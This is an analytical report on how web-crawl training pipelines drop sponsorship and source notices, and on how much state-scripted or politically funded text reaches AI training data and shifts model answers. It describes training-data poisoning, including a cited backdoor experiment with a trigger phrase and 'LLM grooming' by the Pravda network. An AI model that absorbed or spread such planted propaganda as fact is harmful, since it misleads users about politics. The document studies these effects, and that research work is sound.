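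The next programs delete lines or whole pages that don't look like good prose. Under the rules Google's researchers published with the C4 corpus in 2019, a line had to contain at least five words and end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. The filter also deleted any line that mentioned a "privacy policy" or "terms of use".

These rules undo much of the advantage of starting from WET files. C4's rules would delete Elm County Future's notice because it ends with the committee's web address, which has no full stop after it. If the notice ended with "committee" and a full stop instead, it would stay, unless the site had put its privacy link on the same line. The rules would also delete a byline like "By Jane Smith", which is too short and has no full stop. They would keep a place name at the start of the first sentence, because the whole sentence passes,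 and they would keep "This story first appeared in the Elm County Record" if it ended with a full stop.

FineWeb's developers tested C4's punctuation rule and left it out because it removed around 30 percent of the tokens. They use rules that keep or drop whole pages instead, including one that drops a page if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Ordinary articles pass easily, but an "about" page of staff names and job titles may well fail. An "about" page with a few paragraphs on the site's mission would pass, even if it describes a political network as a community newspaper.

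### Repeated lines

A notice that remains after the earlier steps can still be deleted as a duplicate. CCNet, a pipeline that Facebook researchers described in a 2019 paper, turns Common Crawl's WET files into training text. It changes every paragraph to lower case, replaces each digit with a placeholder and removes punctuation and accents. It then computes a hash, a short number used to identify the paragraph, and deletes any paragraph whose hash has already appeared in the part of the crawl being compared.

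The paper estimated that duplicated paragraphs made up 70 percent of the text in a crawl. It lists navigation menus, cookie warnings and contact information among the material that deduplication removes. American election law allows a sponsorship notice to include a street address and telephone number, and such a notice closely resembles contact information. Deduplication also ignores digits, so a footer with an updated year still counts as a duplicate.

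The Llama 3 paper describes a more specific rule, under which Meta divided its documents into groups of 30 million and removed every line that appeared more than six times in a group. If a crawl of two billion pages were divided this way at random, it would make about 67 groups, and a site with 1,000 articles would have about 15 in each on average. If every article carried the same notice, the notice would have about a 99 percent chance of exceeding the limit in any given group. A site with 200 articles would average three per group, and the chance would fall to about 3 percent. If a site's pages were kept together, seven articles would be enough for the notice to be removed.

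Networks are more likely than single sites to lose these signals. If each of the 967 Metric Media outlets in NELA-PS had just 20 pages in the crawl and all those pages shared one footer line, that line would appear almost 300 times per group. Removing it would delete evidence that the sites belong to the same network, even if the line didn't name a funder.

The disclosure laws make this outcome more likely because they encourage standard wording on every page. A committee that puts the same disclaimer under a thousand articles is doing more than the minimum, but the program then counts a thousand identical lines. An original sentence in the body of one article, such as "The Elm County Gas Association paid for the travel behind this report", would appear only once, so the program would keep it.

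Many press releases end with a paragraph about the organisation behind them, which the organisation reuses each time. RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus, removes any run of 50 or more tokens that also appears elsewhere, even if it isn't a whole line. This rule can remove a 60-word paragraph about a trade association, but a 15-word funding notice is too short by itself.

Meta's researchers wrote that their rule removed frequent high-quality text as well as leftover boilerplate, but they kept it because their models scored better with it. They didn't mention sponsorship notices, and keeping or removing those would hardly affect the scores.

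### Near-duplicate removal, with a worked example

Pipelines also compare whole documents, and this step affects repost chains most. FineWeb's version uses MinHash, which first breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either.

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take far too long, so the program estimates similarity from samples. It uses a hash function to give every run a number that looks random, and keeps only the smallest number in each document. Every run in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two documents have the same smallest number when that run appears in both, which happens with probability s.

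FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8. It treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one group. A given group matches with probability s⁸. The probability that all 14 groups fail to match is (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so the probability that the program merges the pair is

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

At s = 0.75, the similarity that FineWeb's developers were aiming at, P is about 77 percent.

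Suppose another site copies a 600-word article from the Elm County Record and adds a 15-word credit line at the end. The original has 600 − 4 = 596 runs of five words, and the copy has 615 − 4 = 611. All 596 runs of the original are also in the copy, so if no run repeats, s = 596/611, or about 0.975. Then s⁸ is about 0.82, and the chance that all 14 groups fail to match is 0.18¹⁴, or about one in 26 billion, so the program will merge the two.

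The credit line makes up a larger share of a shorter article, but this rarely helps. The second row uses the 134-word average that Horne and Gruppi found for pink slime articles.

| Article length | Similarity to a copy with a 15-word credit line | Chance of a merge |
|---|---|---|
| 600 words | 0.975 | over 99.99 percent |
| 134 words | 0.897 | 99.95 percent |
| 60 words | 0.789 | about 90 percent |

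A merge keeps one copy and deletes the other. No rule favors a copy with a credit line, an earlier date or a more reputable address. Li and colleagues describe the choice in the pipeline they studied as arbitrary. If there are two copies, the credited one has roughly an even chance of being deleted. If 40 sister sites carry the story and only one credits the Record, the credit has about a 1 in 40 chance of being kept.

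Merging duplicates can also mislabel legitimate reporting. When a pipeline combines an Associated Press story with a pink slime site's copy, it may keep the text under the pink slime site's address. Someone who later sorted the corpus by domain would then count the AP story as political material. It is just as possible for a paid release to be counted as news because a real newspaper reprinted it.

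FineWeb runs this step separately on each of Common Crawl's crawls. Copies of a story that appears in several crawls are therefore selected from several times, and a credited copy may survive one of those selections. The training data could then contain, for example, three copies of the story without the credit and one with it.

Adding a credit line to a copied article hardly changes its similarity to the original, but light rewriting changes it a lot. If a site replaces every tenth word, half of the five-word runs change. The two versions then share a third of their combined runs, and the chance that the pipeline merges them drops to about 0.2 percent. The pipeline will therefore probably drop either a credited copy or the version it matches, but keep a story that software has reworded and left uncredited as a separate document. Metric Media's founder has said that his network uses AI for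 the writing, though that doesn't show how much of its output is reworded copy.

### Joining documents into training sequences

Models train on sequences of fixed length, often several thousand tokens, so the last program joins documents end to end with a special marker between them and cuts the result into equal pieces. A 600-word article is about 800 tokens long, so with sequences of 8,192 tokens, about one such article in ten gets split. A notice at the top of a split article ends up in a different sequence from the text after the cut, and the model can't use the notice to predict that text.

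An "about" page that survives every filter is a document like any other, and its neighbours in the training sequence are usually unrelated to it. Llama 3's training also prevented the model from using one document to predict the next, so even placing the page next to an article from the same site wouldn't have connected them. The model could still learn the connection if both texts mention the site's name, but many short articles don't.

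The position of a notice matters even when the pipeline keeps it. A model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so a sponsor's name in a notice at the end can't affect any prediction in the article above it. During training, the model can still learn that this kind of article tends to be followed by "Paid for by". Footers come last, so most footer notices have this limited effect at best. Putting the source before the article is a different training method, and it requires somebody to have kept the source.

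### Destroyed signals and hidden signals

Many corpora store a page's source separately from its text. Each entry in FineWeb has a text field and separate fields for the web address, the crawl and the record's identification number. C4 also keeps the address and the time of the crawl. The training program normally reads only the text field, so the model doesn't see the address, although anyone who has the corpus can look it up.

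Once the extractor deletes the footer notice, no field in the corpus contains it, so the signal is destroyed for that corpus. Trafilatura can save an article's author, date and site name as separate metadata. A byline missing from the main text is therefore still recoverable if the corpus builder stores that metadata, but it may be destroyed if the builder keeps only the main text.

A page's address makes no difference to the model during training, because it isn't part of the text the model trains on. But it lets a researcher check the domain against lists of known pink slime networks, or find the same page in Common Crawl's raw file and read the footer that the extractor removed. Li and colleagues already used record numbers and dates to match three versions of the same page, so the matching isn't difficult. A researcher could find Elm County Future's name this way in minutes, but not who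 funds the Elm County Courier-Post, the invented pink slime site, because that page never had a notice.

Near-duplicate removal is harder to reverse because it deletes the whole entry, including the URL. If it removes the Record's original but keeps a copy from another site, the corpus usually has no field linking the two. Rebuilding the repost chain would require searching the raw crawl for the same text again.

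All of this applies to publicly downloadable corpora. The leading labs may keep far more information about each page in their own crawls than FineWeb does, or use extractors that are better at preserving notices. Outsiders can't tell from the finished models whether they do.

### Nobody has measured how many notices survive

No published study appears to count how many sponsorship notices get through a pipeline. Judging by their code, trafilatura and resiliparse's main-content setting very likely remove most footer notices from the corpora that use them. The percentage can't be calculated from the code alone because it depends on where publishers put their notices and how they name the HTML blocks that contain them.

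It would be fairly simple to measure where a crawl pipeline removes sponsorship and provenance notices. A researcher would collect raw Common Crawl pages from sites known to carry notices, such as those of political committees and registered foreign agents, and add republished news stories with credit lines. People would mark each notice by hand and record whether it was in the footer, in a box or in the article. The researcher would then run the pages through each extractor and each later step, checking after every step whether the article and the notice were each still there.

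The useful figure is the share of notices kept in the articles that survive the pipeline. The model can't learn from a page that disappears entirely, so counting that page as a lost notice would overstate the problem. The sample should also include a few pages each from many sites. A thousand pages from one committee would all use the same template, so they would mostly reflect one web designer's choices.

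Extractors can run on a small sample, but the two kinds of duplicate removal can't, because whether a line or an article is kept depends on how many copies are in the rest of the corpus. The easiest way around this is to start from FineWeb, which is already processed and public. A researcher could look up its articles by address, compare each one with Common Crawl's raw copy and count the missing notices. This would cover every step up to the point where documents are joined, but only for articles whose own copy is still in FineWeb.

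## How much politically funded text reaches training data

A claim that propaganda has "entered AI training data" can mean that a page is in a public crawl, that its text is in a processed training corpus, or that a model has learned it. Anyone can check the crawl by looking up a web address in Common Crawl's index. Outsiders can search a processed corpus only if the developer publishes it. To find out whether a closed model learned a text, researchers have to test the model itself, usually by giving it the beginning of the text and seeing whether it produces the rest.

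A page collected by Common Crawl may never reach a training corpus. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Crawl has collected over 300 billion pages, which probably contain more than 100 trillion tokens, while language models typically train on between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Even a 20-trillion-token corpus built entirely from Common Crawl would leave out about four-fifths of the archive.

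### Political and state sites in Common Crawl

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for 326 domains known to follow Chinese information controls, including government websites and state media, and found content from 325. Common Crawl therefore doesn't keep state media out, but the search recorded only whether each domain appeared, so a ministry with one archived page counts the same as a news agency with a million. Because Common Crawl samples the web broadly, a search for almost any 326 established sites would probably give a similar result.

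*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gives some figures on volume. It covers the Pravda network, which has used AI tools to publish millions of pro-Kremlin items. DFRLab thinks the network's operators almost certainly want to influence language models, a tactic that another research group, the American Sunlight Project, calls "LLM grooming."

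In November 2024, Common Crawl's entire archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's sitemap, a list of page addresses that helps crawlers find every article. Ordinary news sites publish sitemaps too, so having one isn't evidence of a plan to reach AI models. The number of pages listed on the sitemap grew much faster than the number in the archive, so the crawler was falling behind.

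Forty thousand pages out of 300 billion is about one in 7.5 million. DFRLab acknowledges that the share is tiny but expects the pages to affect answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The share within a subject does matter more than the overall share. But the audit doesn't compare the number of Pravda pages with the number of other pages about, say, the war in Ukraine, so the share within any subject is unknown.

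DFRLab also cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. The researchers trained models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. No other training documents conflicted with that response to the phrase, whereas a Pravda article about Ukraine competes with a huge amount of other reporting. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many articles it would take to change a model's political answers.

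Common Crawl archives some sites without their text. Glassbridge is Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other identities. The network's sites load their articles with scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. DFRLab checked several of the archived pages and found no article text in any. A count by domain would still have included these pages. But Glassbridge sites also carry press releases that advertisers and others pay for, and those pages don't depend on scripts, so their text did reach the archive.

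### State-scripted text in a processed corpus

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) ranked the websites in Google's C4, a processed corpus, by how much text they contributed. Government sites with .gov addresses supplied a significant portion, and the top 25 sites included the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government funds. The Washington Post later ranked about 15 million sites in C4 and placed RT, the Russian state broadcaster, 65th and Breitbart 159th, according to metehanai's *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*. C4's filters evidently let large state and partisan outlets through. These rankings count only the text on an outlet's own domain, not any copies elsewhere.

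Researchers have to search by text to find the copies. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this for China in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026. The first two of the paper's six studies concern what is in training data and what models have memorised, and the other four mostly concern models' output about governments.

Waight and colleagues compiled two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has about 530,000 articles from 2012 to 2022 that Chinese newspapers printed as their own news, but that the researchers traced to central government scripts. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared both with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl.

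Their measure starts from runs of five consecutive words, as FineWeb's near-duplicate removal does, but it looks for much weaker resemblance. If no run repeats within a document, the cosine similarity of two documents is

shared runs ÷ √(runs in the first × runs in the second).

Waight and colleagues counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two 600-word documents have 596 five-word runs each, so they need about 120 shared runs, which a single copied passage of about 124 words would provide. If one of the documents is instead a 2,400-word web page with several items, the copied passage has to be about 243 words long. The makers of CulturaX had already removed near-duplicates, but a page that shares only one passage with another would usually survive that step.

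To check the threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text had copied the other or both had copied a third. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6 percent and the other in 94.8 percent. Both saw it more often in pairs with higher scores. A small share of the weakest matches may therefore be coincidence. The assistants also found that most matched pages were not reprints. Many were collections of unrelated items, with the official text in only one section.

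The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention Chinese political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The overall rate therefore greatly understates the share of matching documents in training data on topics such as a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

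Waight and colleagues note that the 1.64 percent is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is uneven because they found the state text by its wording, wherever it appeared, but counted Wikipedia only by its web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, 0.13 percent of documents matched, so the fair ratio is about 12 to 1. The difference is still striking because the two reference collections were of similar size.

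A matching page shares text with state-coordinated media, but the state didn't necessarily pay for the page. It could be a forum where someone pasted a speech, or a foreign newspaper article that quoted an official one. On the other hand, the two collections cover only some of the ways the Chinese government influences the press. When the researchers repeated the search with more than seven million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of state television news, the match rates were higher.

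### What a domain label could recover

Only 12.2 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain. Waight and colleagues checked web addresses against Chinese government domains and a list of 3,383 Chinese news sites, excluding two parts of CulturaX with missing or faulty addresses. Their list is probably incomplete, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

The ten domains with the most matches include predictable sources, such as Xinhua and the website of China's State Council, but also the websites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Together, the ten account for only about 21,400 documents, or 0.7 percent of all matches. Blocking or labelling them would therefore barely reduce the amount of unlabelled state text.

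UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* quotes one of the researchers on how official phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment." Near-duplicate removal can further obscure the source, for example by keeping a machine manufacturer's copy of a text and deleting Xinhua's.

Suppose a developer marked all pages from domains on the researchers' list, and only those, as "government or news". The paper's percentages are enough to estimate how well the mark would work, assuming pages without usable addresses resemble the rest.

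| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all Chinese documents | 7.64% | 92.36% |
| Share of matched documents | 12.2% | 87.8% |
| Chance that a document in the group matches | about 2.6% | about 1.6% |

Almost nine in ten matched documents would have no mark. A marked page would also be only slightly more likely than an unmarked one to contain the scripted text, because the list includes many news sites that mostly publish other things. A label for government sites alone would identify the publisher more precisely but cover even fewer copies.

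Labeling each page with its exact domain wouldn't solve this. The biotech company's domain correctly identifies the site, but not the Publicity Department that scripted a paragraph on it. Recovering the original source requires matching the text against a collection of known originals. Waight and colleagues could do this because other research had already identified the scripts among some ten million newspaper articles. For paid political text in the United States, the nearest equivalents to such a collection are NELA-PS and the copies that foreign agents file with the Justice Department.

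The 12 percent figure might not apply to American pink slime. Chinese newspapers have to print the government's scripts, and officials, companies and ordinary users repeat the standard phrases. Pink slime sites copy mostly from other sites in their own networks, according to Horne and Gruppi, so a list of the networks' domains could plausibly cover a much larger share of their text. But NELA-PS doesn't measure how often unrelated websites copy from pink slime sites, and the list would miss those copies.

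### Testing whether a model has memorised a text

If a model can continue a distinctive text almost word for word, that text was very likely in its training data, probably more than once. Failure to continue a text is only weak evidence that it was absent. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), could recite about 1 percent of its training data. Larger models memorise more, but failure is still weak evidence for them.

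DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has been pretrained but not further trained to act as a chatbot. It gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 RT article that repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost verbatim. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, which DFRLab thinks is the likely reason.

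That explanation is uncertain. Meta's paper on Llama 3 says the company kept only the latest version of each web address and removed near-duplicates across the dataset. If all 17 copies had the same address, only one should have remained. The model may have learned the article from other sites that reposted or quoted it, or from duplicates that Meta's process missed. Without access to Meta's data, DFRLab couldn't tell which.

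The same uncertainty applies to the paid press releases. Llama also reproduced, almost word for word, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War, timed for President Biden's democracy summit in March 2023. The release also went out through PR Newswire, a commercial distributor whose releases many websites republish. The model's training data therefore included paid state material, but perhaps from a site with no connection to Glassbridge. Llama could also reproduce telephone numbers and web addresses from announcements by firms linked to the network.

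By contrast, DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023. DFRLab concluded that a text's presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model trains on it. The conclusion is correct, since Meta filters its data, but the failure to reproduce text doesn't prove it. If Meta had trained on every page and the model could recite 1 percent of them, a researcher who tested 50 random pages would still have about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding none it could recite.

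DFRLab could not run a useful memorisation test for the Pravda network because most Pravda articles are newer than Llama 3.1's training data, which ends in December 2023. The audit's only evidence for that network therefore comes from the crawl. DFRLab also notes that Llama 3.1 is about two generations old and that nobody can reconstruct a model's training data exactly from its completions.

### Memorised phrases in commercial models

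The second study by Waight and colleagues tested commercial models more systematically. The researchers used a statistical method to choose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

The comparison score was the edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other) divided by the length of the longer text. An ending that scored under 0.4 counted as memorised. For a 20-character ending, this allows up to seven changes, so some "memorised" endings differ noticeably from the original. With a stricter limit of 0.2, about half of the memorised state phrases still qualified.

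Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on the general phrases. These percentages don't measure how much of the training data came from the state, because the researchers chose repeated phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

The state phrases were harder to predict from their openings than the general phrases, which counts against the objection that official slogans can be guessed without being memorised. The researchers measured how much the continuations of each ten-word opening varied in a sample of CulturaX. They used entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is the share of cases with continuation x. Entropy is zero if an opening always continues in the same way. The median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the general ones.

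The general phrases aren't an ideal comparison, though. Many of the memorised examples are boilerplate, including notices that an article is "reprinted from other media" and doesn't represent the site's views. The median general opening appeared 3,469 times in the sample, compared with 89 for the median state opening. Labs that delete frequently repeated lines would therefore remove more of the general phrases, which could make the state phrases look better memorised.

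These examples also show that some repost notices get through commercial pipelines often enough for models to learn them. But the models mostly learned the standard disclaimer, which usually doesn't name the original publisher.

In another test, the researchers took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and chose three consecutive sentences at random from each. Claude 3 Opus completed 26 of these passages, GPT-3.5 completed ten, GPT-4o nine, GPT-4 four and Claude 3 Sonnet one. These results are stronger evidence than the slogans were that the models had trained on whole official articles, because a three-sentence passage is much harder to guess. Not all of the memorised text is persuasive material, since it includes a central bank interest rate cut and a public holiday schedule as well as Xi's speeches.

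The researchers repeated the phrase test in 2026 on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Co-author Solomon Messing writes that they completed the phrases at "substantially higher rates," and that the rates for state phrases were still at or above those for general web text.

Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers originally checked only the beginning of a model's answer for the expected ending, but now look for it anywhere in the answer, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website. They rescored the older models the same way, but the newer models could write answers up to four times as long, which left more room for a match. Only the newer models were told to continue the text without commentary. Comparing state and general phrases within one model is more reliable because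 both kinds of phrase were tested the same way.

### No count for American pink slime sites

There seems to be no published count of pages from American pink slime sites in any open corpus. The evidence above comes mostly from Russian and Chinese state material, so it would be a mistake to apply the Chinese percentages to Metric Media.

NELA-PS allows a rough estimate. Its 7.9 million articles average 134 words, which makes about 1.06 billion words, or 1.4 billion tokens. FineWeb had about 15 trillion tokens at its release in 2024. If every NELA-PS article were in FineWeb exactly once, they would make up about 0.01 percent of it. The real figure is probably lower, because Common Crawl collects only some pages from most sites and near-duplicate removal would delete many of the template stories. It could be higher if copies from several crawls survived.

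Politically funded text could be a small share of training data overall but a large share of the text about a particular place. A pink slime site may publish a story every week about a school board in rural Illinois that a national newspaper never mentions. A useful count would therefore report the share for particular towns, officials and local elections as well as the total.

A researcher could easily match the domains of the 1,093 NELA-PS outlets against the addresses in FineWeb and add up the documents and tokens. The researcher would then search for the articles' text on other domains, since the Chinese results show how much a domain count can miss. The researcher would also have to separate out the stories that pink slime sites took from the Associated Press and real local papers.

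## Whether politically funded text changes what models say

Training a model on thousands of partisan articles does not necessarily change its political answers. To look for an effect, some researchers compare the slant of a training corpus with the slant of the model trained on it, which can show that the two match but not why. Others train an existing model further on political text and measure how its answers change.

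### Political slant in open training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose training corpora don't overlap. They drew random samples of about 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the others, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" covering both recipes and centrist editorials.

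| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction examples | OLMo 3, later training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
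| Preference examples | OLMo 3, later training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

These labels describe what a document argues, not who paid for it. A Courier story and an unpaid blog post that take the same side get the same label, and a Metric Media story about gas prices is labeled neutral.

The classifier misses some political articles and mislabels some neutral ones. On 2,923 news articles that people had rated, it recognised 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the true skew could be larger than the table suggests. However, it also gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral articles. That rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since only about 6 percent of Dolma 3 got a political label. But neutral pages make up nearly all of the corpus, so if the classifier wrongly marked just 2 percent of them as left-leaning, those errors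 would account for about half of Dolma 3's left-leaning total. A second test used documents from Dolma but included no neutral ones, so it couldn't measure this error.

The classifier's instructions may add to the problem because they list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses against 94 popular American news outlets. Depending on the corpus, 80 to 86 percent of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79 percent, counted as left-leaning.

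### Why the match between data and models is weak evidence

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' positions using 239 statements on matters such as free childcare, taken from European websites that help voters choose a party. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and instructions, then averaged the answers into a score from −1 to 1 for each of eight policy areas. They scored the training documents on the same scale with the formula (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59.

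Across the eight areas, the average correlation between a model's scores and its data's scores was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For Pythia it was 0.66, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero.

A general lean to the left is enough to produce a correlation of 0.88, even if the model and the data don't match closely on each issue. Support is the left-wing position in four of the areas, such as welfare, and the right-wing position in the other four, such as limits on migration. If the data and the model both lean left, both will have high scores in the first four areas and low scores in the rest. By the paper's counts for RefinedWeb, an imaginary model that scored 0.2 on every policy the left supports and −0.2 on every policy the right supports would have a correlation of 0.91 with that corpus. Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, reached 0.88.

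The result also can't link a model specifically to its own corpus, because the four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Falcon2 would match Pythia's data about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues caution that their correlations don't show that changing the data would change the model.

### Adding state-scripted articles to Llama

The third of the six studies by Waight and colleagues provides better evidence, because it changed the training text and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Training a large model from scratch several times would have cost too much, so they used continued pretraining, which means training a finished model on extra documents by the same method used to train it originally. They chose Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, because its training data contained very little Chinese and therefore hardly any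 Chinese state media.

Separate copies of the model trained on three sets of Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles that the central government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages of similar length, from which the researchers had removed anything resembling state-coordinated text

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. They then trained every saved version, and the original Llama, on the same 6,706 mostly English examples of instructions and answers so that the models could respond to questions.

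The test used 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o chose whether the new version's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. If the added text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the new version's answer about half the time. It chose that answer almost 80 percent of the time when the new version had been trained on 6,400 scripted examples. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so chance can't explain the result.

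All three sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. The web pages show how much of the change comes from adding Chinese text alone. The unscripted articles add the style and subjects of state-controlled news. Scripted and unscripted articles share a language, a kind of publication and a general topic, so the difference between their effects probably comes from what the government wrote.

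However, the matching was rough. Its topics were as broad as "local politics", so a scripted article about a party meeting could be paired with an unscripted one about road repairs, and some of the difference may come from the events covered. But the comparison understates the effect of state control as a whole, because the unscripted articles came from controlled newspapers too.

The percentage shows how often the new answers were more favourable, but not by how much. Some of the changes were large. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages both answered yes. After training on 64,000 unscripted articles, the model answered no and described a hybrid system. After training on the same number of scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy. When GPT-4o rated the answers one at a time instead of in pairs, the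 scripted articles again had the largest effect.

The change was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese, and it was smaller in English. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the model hadn't just become more positive about all governments.

Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model, using the same settings. Again, the scripted articles made its answers about China more favourable, and the effect spread to other languages.

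The experiment by Waight and colleagues doesn't show that 6,400 articles are enough to influence a commercial model. The articles amount to at most 3.3 million tokens, a minute fraction of the roughly two trillion in Llama 2's original training. But the model was trained on them last and all together, and later training examples tend to have more influence than earlier ones. In normal pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other documents, some of which would contradict them. The researchers acknowledge this difference and describe their experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. Research on small numbers of planted documents, including *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the question, because it concerns harmful behaviour, often after a trigger phrase, and not political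 opinion.

### The same question in Chinese and English

Nobody outside the labs can add or remove text from a commercial model's pretraining data, so in their fourth study Waight and colleagues tested for state media influence indirectly, by comparing answers about China in Chinese and English. A model relies more on Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese, so if state media influences it, its Chinese answers should be more favourable than its English ones.

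They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt, chose the one more favourable to the leader, institution or country the question was about. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

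That second average hides some variation, because the assistants clearly preferred the Chinese version for some of those questions and the English version for others. When a language model judged the answers, Chinese prompts also tended to produce more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, though not about the United States or Britain. For questions about China, the judging model chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 72.6 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for the more capable GPT-4o. The figure was 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 68.8 percent for the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet.

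The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. About half of the Chinese political requests to ChatGPT in the sample were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay. Slanted text of this kind could easily end up on the web with no sign of where the slant came from.

The difference between languages could have causes other than state media. People who write in Chinese may have more favourable views of China for other reasons, and their unscripted posts are in the training data too. In the Llama experiment, even the ordinary web pages made answers more favourable. The labs may also train their models differently in each language. Comparing languages would also miss a slant in a model that favours the government equally in both. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favourable answer about China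 than GPT-4o on 99 percent of the questions, in English as well as Chinese.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers. Waight and colleagues asked four commercial models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language. The lower a country scored on the World Press Freedom Index, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government compared with the English ones. In countries with a free press, the answers in both languages were about equally favourable, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical.

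The researchers also asked the models about China and the United States in the same languages. The pattern didn't appear for either country, so these languages don't produce more favorable answers about every government.

A government that controls the press can publish its own material and suppress criticism. A model trained on what remains may favour the government even if its training data contains no scripted articles. The sixth study can't separate the effect of suppression from the effect of scripted articles. This matters for comparisons with pink slime, because an American donor who pays for a thousand articles still can't remove a rival paper's coverage.

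Waight and colleagues repeated the tests on newer models in 2026, and the main findings held. Every current model they tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and the favourability of local-language answers was −0.89. The method changed somewhat, according to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website. A panel of six models judged most of the answers, and the researchers left out of each model's score any question it refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent, so their scores cover rather different sets of questions.

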